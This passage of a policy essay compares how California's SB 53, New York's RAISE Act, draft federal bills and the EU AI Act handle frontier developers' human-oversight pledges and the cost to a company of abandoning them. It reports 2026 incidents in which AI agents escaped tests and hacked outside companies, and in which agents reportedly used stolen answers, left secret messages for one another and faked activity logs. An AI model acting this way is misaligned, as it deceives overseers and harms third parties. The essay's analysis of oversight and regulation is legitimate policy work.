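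But a covered employee is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility this way. An engineer who noticed an unapproved model while fixing a server would probably fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it doesn't give them all of SB 53's additional rights. SB 53 doesn't protect either the engineer or the safety researcher for going to a journalist.

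### Where the Act deals with human control

SB 53 addresses human control mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or engages in "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

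A large developer's framework therefore has to address models that escape the developer's control, and specifically the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. These provisions make the developer explain how it plans to keep control, which the White House accord and most company statements do not cover in any detail.

None of them requires people to be able to stop a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill required a developer to disclose whether it could shut a model down, but not to maintain that ability. That version also required annual outside audits, which the legislature later dropped.

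California came close to imposing both duties. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required a kill switch and annual audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under such a law, a developer could not escape the duties by editing its framework, because they would not depend on it.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It would therefore add little to the limits on military use that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon.

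### The sample pledge ignored, deleted or never written

Suppose a large developer has put the sample pledge in its statutory framework and then starts using a frontier model that its committee has never seen. The company has failed to comply with its own framework, and it owes a penalty even if the model harms nobody.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also a fifth of the $5 million refund that a single bank might write into its contract. If the company had a 20% chance of getting caught and paying the maximum, the expected sanction, q·s, would be $200,000.

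The total could be higher, because the Act does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each unapproved model as a separate violation, the penalties for 30 models could reach $30 million. Falsely stating that the committee had approved them would be a further violation. Even so, a developer that spends billions a year could treat these sums as a minor expense. That is harder to do with European fines, because they grow with revenue.

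The Attorney General might have other remedies, because SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law. He could cite a breach of SB 53 to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law ordering the company to consult its committee. A rival or customer that lost money might try the same. But a court could decide that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the Act.

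The company may also be able to keep the Act from covering the pledge in the first place. The Act defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework. If the sample pledge appeared only in a document like the Responsible Scaling Policy, breaking it might not violate the duty to follow the framework. Even if the pledge covered every model, the company could argue that the statutory framework doesn't extend to models that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

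A developer can more easily repeal the pledge. It can delete the sentence from its framework, start the model the next day and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. Saying that competitors do not wait for a committee would apparently be enough. The Act also allows more time than Anthropic's own policy, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

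Delaying publication has some legal risk. If the old framework stayed online for three more weeks, readers would still believe that a committee approved every model, and the Attorney General could call the framework a misleading statement about compliance. He might also argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. A careful company would avoid both arguments by posting the new text on Monday.

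The company could not delete its framework altogether. It would still have to describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. But it could assign that review to the chief executive or to the team that built the model, and the Act doesn't require the reviewer to be human.

A third developer that never wrote the pledge would not violate SB 53 by starting a model without a committee, as long as it followed whatever procedure it did describe. A company that promises a committee and skips it once can therefore owe $1 million, while one that never promised or had a committee owes nothing. Like the laws on deception, SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from its framework.

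SB 53 therefore adds little to either the expected sanction (q·s) or the burden of repeal (d) in the formula for the cost of abandonment. For a frontier developer, both are still tiny compared with a month's lead over a rival. The loss of trust from breaking the promise (r1) or withdrawing it (r2) can still deter the company, and the best argument for the Act concerns those two quantities.

### The case for publicity and a record of reasons

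*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, a serious risk may materialise first. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and use for later laws. The report calls the Act "a critical first step" and says California must still build up its capacity to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the group knows the system well but is not fully independent of it.

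The duty to publish reasons makes it harder for a company to drop a safeguard unnoticed. xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status without an announcement, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. If it had deleted a material safeguard from a framework under SB 53, it would have had to publish the change and explain it within 30 days. Journalists, customers and legislators could then have asked whether the reason was good.

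A developer can repeal a pledge for a bad reason, but it also has to be honest about that reason. Suppose it writes that it abolished its committee because another team now does the same checks, when no such team exists. That is a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for it.

Breaking the law can also hurt a company more than breaking a promise. A competitor bidding for the same government contract could use an official finding that a developer violated SB 53, and so could shareholders claiming that the company misled them. The resulting losses could easily exceed $1 million, but only if somebody makes the finding.

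So far, publicity does not seem to hold companies to their promises for long. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published its reasons at once, so it would have complied with the law even if its policy had counted as its statutory framework. Later that year, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their commitments.

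Fortune (2026) reported an encouraging case in August. OpenAI had reportedly paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required a halt at that level. If that requirement still applied, continuing would have been illegal as well as embarrassing. The law may have helped the employees who wanted to stop make their case, but the delay surely cost OpenAI more than the maximum penalty for one violation, so the fine alone probably doesn't explain the pause.

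### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

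OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe this model had that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows how much a company gains by writing the rule it must follow. A court would have to decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI could offer evidence of what it intended. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. OpenAI could also clarify the text in its own favour for the next model.

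By early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a case over the allegation, or one seeking the Act's own penalty for anything else.

### How the 2026 agent incidents came to light

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 seemed to be the kind of event SB 53 was written for. KQED reported that Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

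OpenAI may have had no duty to report the attack to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against each of the four kinds of incident. Three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards, so they did not apply. The fourth, deception, has several parts:

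| Part of the definition | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| It did so outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was for hacking skills in a closed environment, not for escape | The escape still happened during a test |
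| The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents could attack a real company without instructions | Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited |

Arnold and Llerena thought the last part was the hardest to satisfy. When they wrote in July, the public also didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

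That evidence makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke. It also exposes a flaw in the rule, which requires a developer to report this kind of incident only if it involved deception and a materially greater risk. Often nobody can establish either until after an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the report should come before the investigation, and that unexpected behaviour or a security failure should be enough to require a report.

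A mandatory report might not have added much. SB 53 requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The outside investigators learned far more, but on OpenAI's terms. They examined only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards had been.

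Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had entered outside companies' systems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due from 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised and include only reportable incidents.

At the August hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." This doesn't mean that companies are breaking the law, but the system was meant to produce evidence for legislators, and a senior legislator still could not tell whether companies were complying.

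OpenAI agreed that the Act was too weak. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported the company's request in August and noted that it had originally opposed the law. A broader duty to report would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so asking for one puts the company at less of a disadvantage than a unilateral promise would.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of his November lawsuit cites two older laws instead of SB 53, and neither depends on whether OpenAI followed its framework or whether the incident was reportable. He alleges in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable"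 because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

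The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped that ban and brought most of the law into line with California's. The law firm Davis Polk summarises a large frontier developer's main duty as having to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

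| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue test for a large developer | More than $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
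| Who oversees it | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |

The most important difference may be the regulator. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additional rules on incident response, ownership, penalties and regulatory oversight. New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, has broad powers to make rules and enforce the Act. An agency that regularly examines companies is more likely to notice a missing committee than a prosecutor who waits for a complaint.

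Rulemaking could also make repeal harder. For example, if the department had the authority to require a developer to announce a material change 60 days before it took effect, the burden of repeal, d, would include a two-month wait. A developer that wanted to start its model the next day would have to keep the committee or break the law. Whether the department will use its powers this way is unknown, and a company would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond disclosure.

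Current law would treat the sample pledge much the same in New York as in California. Ignoring the committee twice could cost the company up to $4 million in New York, compared with up to $2 million in California. The company would face no penalty for openly deleting the pledge or for never writing it.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Arnold and Llerena found that all three define a critical safety incident identically, so the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed in California also exists in New York and Illinois.

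### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pass a law that pre-empts, or overrides, these state duties. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Developers that dislike the state rules can therefore lobby Congress instead of trying to change three state laws.

President Trump cannot override state AI laws on his own. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The agencies must still persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, and Hochul still signed the RAISE Act and its amendments.

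In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the override covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and Congress put nothing comparable in their place, a company could again ignore its own framework without facing a state penalty.

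Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

That could be a good trade for human-oversight pledges. A duty of care applies to what a company does, so the company could not escape the duty by deleting a promise. A developer that abolished its committee would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care before using a dangerous model, and its old pledge might be evidence of what reasonable care required. A power to block a model could also prevent harm, whereas SB 53 can only penalise a company afterwards. Much would depend on whether the final text covered models used internally, because a rule that covered only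 releases would not apply to the sample pledge.

None of this is law yet. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September, and by early December Congress had enacted neither a general override nor a federal safety law for frontier models. Negotiators could also separate the two parts of the Senate draft. Most developers would welcome a single national rule, but they have much less reason to want a federal official who can block their next model. A bill with the override but not the blocking power would leave the sample pledge weaker than it is now.

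## What the European Union's AI Act requires whatever a company has promised

The Senate draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The European Union already has a similar law, the AI Act of 2024. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an account of how enforcement began, explains that the Act covers foreign companies if they supply AI to the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output.

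SB 53 makes a developer follow whatever framework it has written, while the AI Act sets duties directly. A developer that deleted its framework, its usage policy and every pledge on its website would still have the same duties under the Act, because only the EU's legislators can remove them.

Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and requires that people be able to oversee the system. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts loss of control among these risks.

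### Article 14 and the power to stop a system

An AI system can be high-risk because of the field people use it in. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these fields. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already has to meet EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

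1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. A loan officer would have to know that the system performs badly for, say, self-employed applicants, understand what a score of 62 means, and be able to approve a loan the system has rejected. If the system began rejecting everyone, somebody would have to be able to stop it.

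The Act divides this work between the maker (the "provider") and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). The maker must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the deployer must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. In the example, the software company supplies the override, and the bank trains its loan officers and lets them use it.

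Unlike the sample pledge, these duties last as long as the system is in use. They also give overseers the means to intervene and some of the knowledge they need to recognise a risk. But no law can make a loan officer care about the outcome, and the maker has to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The rule closest to the sample pledge concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, just as a model under the sample pledge stays switched off until it is approved. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

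### How legislators postponed Article 14

None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several rules at once.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
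| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* lists the new dates for Article 14. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

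The Commission changed course quickly. In September 2025 its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, still opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the Commission was about to propose one. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

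No single developer could have arranged this delay. The Commission had to propose it, and the European Parliament and national governments had to agree, which took about eight months. But companies can ask together, as the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, did in July 2025 when they called for a two-year pause. The burden of repeal, d, is very high for one company facing a statute. Once legislators want a delay, though, every company gets it without breaking or withdrawing a promise.

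The later dates may also have a lasting effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the omnibus clarified the scope of the Act's grace period for makers of existing high-risk systems. In general, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A maker of hiring software therefore has another 16 months to launch a product that does not have to comply with Article 14 as long as its design stays roughly the same.

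### Duties on models with systemic risk

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European duties but not SB 53. Some of the recent Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may also fall between the two thresholds.

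A company can contest the presumption by arguing that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert by a simple majority of its members, and that an alert can lead to a designation. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission, and held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026.

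Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and hacking. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, these risks include potential loss of control.

The word "mitigate" makes the AI Act stronger than SB 53, which allows a weak procedure as long as the company describes and follows it. EU regulators can find a procedure inadequate even if the company never promised a better one.

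The duty to report incidents is less clear. The Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it sets no deadline in days for these models. It also does not settle how serious an incident must be. For high-risk systems, the law firm Latham & Watkins lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's server and leaves without damaging anything may cause none of these.

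OpenAI appears to have read the duty narrowly. It notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed in September that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, partly to find a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

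Soares says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv is more cautious about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, and its caution seems justified while the facts are in dispute. Euractiv also wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported its agents' hijacking of the German website, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. A late filing would explain the difference.

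### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Article 55 sets out what developers must achieve but not how to achieve it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail, and signing it is voluntary. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, regulators expect a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with regulators.

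A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets Article 55. A company that hasn't signed has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, so it will probably face more questions and be less certain that its answers will be accepted.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Soares reports that they committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, to report cyber incidents, and to introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Under these terms, a developer whose agent caused a serious incident by escaping from a test would have to reassess the model's risks as well as repair the test environment, and add safeguards if it found the risks unacceptable.

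The Code's commitments are firmer than those in the White House accord because the Act requires the Commission to take them into account when it sets a fine. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that left it would still have the duties in Article 55. A signatory can also reword its safety framework, but the new version must still satisfy the Act, and the company is no longer the final judge of whether it does.

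### The AI Office's powers and who can complain

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. It has had four main powers since 2 August 2026:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to the model itself and even its source code |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
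| 101 | Impose fines |

A company can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before punishing a developer for hiding something. An order under Article 93 is formally a request, but a company that ignores it can also be fined.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

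Fines will take time to impose. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, and gives it access to the file and a chance to answer in writing. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These protections are reasonable, but a case about one month's use of an unapproved model could easily continue after the company has retired the model.

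Anyone can complain to the AI Office. 高 describes a tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A complainant doesn't need to own shares, have a contract or have lost money. But the AI Office decides whether to open a case, and a complaint doesn't entitle anyone to compensation.

The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, put the number of staff working on AI safety at 40 out of 140.

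### What the AI Office has done so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had asked many questions but had opened no formal case against a frontier developer under these powers. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. These requests were a change from March, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official had complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information.

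The agents' escapes led the Commission to take a sharper tone. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

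In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the questions to leading developers included whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

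*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's reach is least certain for models that a company uses only internally, which are the models the sample pledge covers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing products on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a product is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the escapes, because they happened during tests.

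The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text partly supports this reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which it can learn before training ends.

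The Act's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it. One says the duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Much therefore depends on what the model does:

- If a developer is testing a model that it plans to sell next month, the Commission's argument is strong, because the risk assessment has to be ready by the launch anyway.
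- If an unreleased model writes the code for a chatbot on sale in Europe, the developer will struggle to call that work inessential to its product.
- If a research model contributes to no product, the developer has the better argument, at least until the model breaks into somebody else's computers.

OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one it never released, according to The Next Web. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, the Commission could base a case on it. Bloomberg's sources also suggested treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, in which case the Commission would not have to establish which model did what.

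Even if the Commission won, its remedies would have a gap. It can withdraw a model from the European market, but a model used only inside an office in San Francisco isn't on that market, so the main threat would be a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify in advance what they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

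### Which parts of the sample pledge the Act already requires

Suppose a frontier developer that sells models in Europe adopts the sample pledge. Some of what it promises is already a legal duty, or will be:

| Words of the pledge | Required by the Act | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| "No model" | Risk controls for models with systemic risk; oversight of high-risk uses from December 2027 | Covering every other model |
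| "is put to work inside the company" | Risk controls, if the Commission's reading is right | A rule that clearly covers all internal use |
| "until" | Nothing that fixes a waiting period before internal use | Waiting |
| "a named human committee" | Competent overseers, but only for high-risk uses | The committee and its members' names |
| "approves it" | The power to override or stop a high-risk system | A veto before first use |

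The Act would thus require developers to achieve much of the pledge's purpose, but it would mandate almost none of the pledge's procedures. A developer could comply with Article 55 through automated monitoring and a decision by its chief executive, if these actually kept the risk down.

Article 14 would rarely apply inside an AI company, because the list of high-risk uses does not include using a model to write code or do research. It would apply if the company used its model to screen job applicants. As both maker and user of that system, the company would have to supply the stop button and appoint someone to use it.

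Deleting the pledge would not in itself breach anything. But if the developer had told the AI Office that the committee was how it controlled the risk from internal models, it would need a replacement that worked as well. If it kept citing a committee that no longer met, it could be fined for misleading the office. The Act therefore gives the pledge some protection that SB 53 does not, since in California publishing a reason for the change is enough.

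A little-noticed provision of the Act can also make a pledge irrevocable. If the AI Office is worried about a model, it can begin a structured dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding. A company under investigation could offer the sample pledge to end its case, and once the pledge was binding, the company could not repeal it alone. This may be the most realistic way to keep a company from revoking the pledge, because it requires no new law and the company has an immediate reason to agree.

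### Slow standards, vague duties and political pressure

The official reason for postponing Article 14 was that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets the relevant European standards, which would cover matters such as how to test a stop function. Uuk reported that CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write these standards, had fallen so far behind that they announced exceptional measures in the autumn of 2025. The law firm CMS defends the delay in *Digital omnibus on AI*, arguing that it does not "change core safeguards" and that compliance has to be feasible. That argument is fair to the companies, but it does little for a person whom a bank's software turns down in the spring of 2027, when nobody will yet be obliged to be able to overrule the software.

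A related complaint is that the duties are vague even when they apply. According to SAIG, a Dutch-language guide, research by the Knowledge Centre Data & Society found that Article 14's flexibility makes it hard to put into practice, and that organisations need concrete examples and criteria. Oversight can also fail when people follow the rule. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea", although overseers often can't tell how a model reached its result.

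Vagueness is less harmful in the AI Act than in a company's own framework, because regulators and courts decide what the Act's words mean. A broad duty is also harder to evade with a clever definition. For incident reports, however, the company first decides whether an incident must be reported, and nobody may review that decision if the incident stays secret. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch advises the regulator as a member of the EU's Scientific Panel. A list of reportable events and a fixed deadline would close most of this gap.

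Politics may be the greater danger. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates the EU's trade deals, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or expertise.

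The duties on frontier models remain in place so far. Legislators left them out of the delay, enforcement began on schedule, and the first requests followed within a month. Article 14 is further from being enforced because it depends largely on national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

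## What would make a pledge costly to abandon

The European Union can fine a frontier developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, far more than California or New York can. Putting numbers into the formula for the cost of abandonment shows that even a fine of that size may not be enough to make a company keep the sample pledge.

### A $900 million fine that does not deter

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion. Its committee needs a month to approve a model, and the company would gain $500 million by skipping that step and starting one model a month early. Its lawyers put q, the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach, at 0.3. All the inputs in this example are illustrative.

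If the company risks one penalty of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, the expected sanction is tiny:

**0.3 × $1 million = $0.3 million**

A fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million:

**0.3 × $900 million = $270 million**

The company would still expect a net gain of $230 million. The fine alone would deter it only if q were above 500/900, or about 0.56. With q at 0.3, the fine would have to be about $1.67 billion, or 5.6% of turnover.

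Lost trust adds to these amounts. Suppose the company expects to lose $100 million in business and staff if it breaks its promise (r1), and $40 million if it openly withdraws the promise (r2). The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Illustrative case | Breach (q·s + r1) | Repeal (d + r2) | Cost of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty, free repeal | 100.3 | 40 | 40 |
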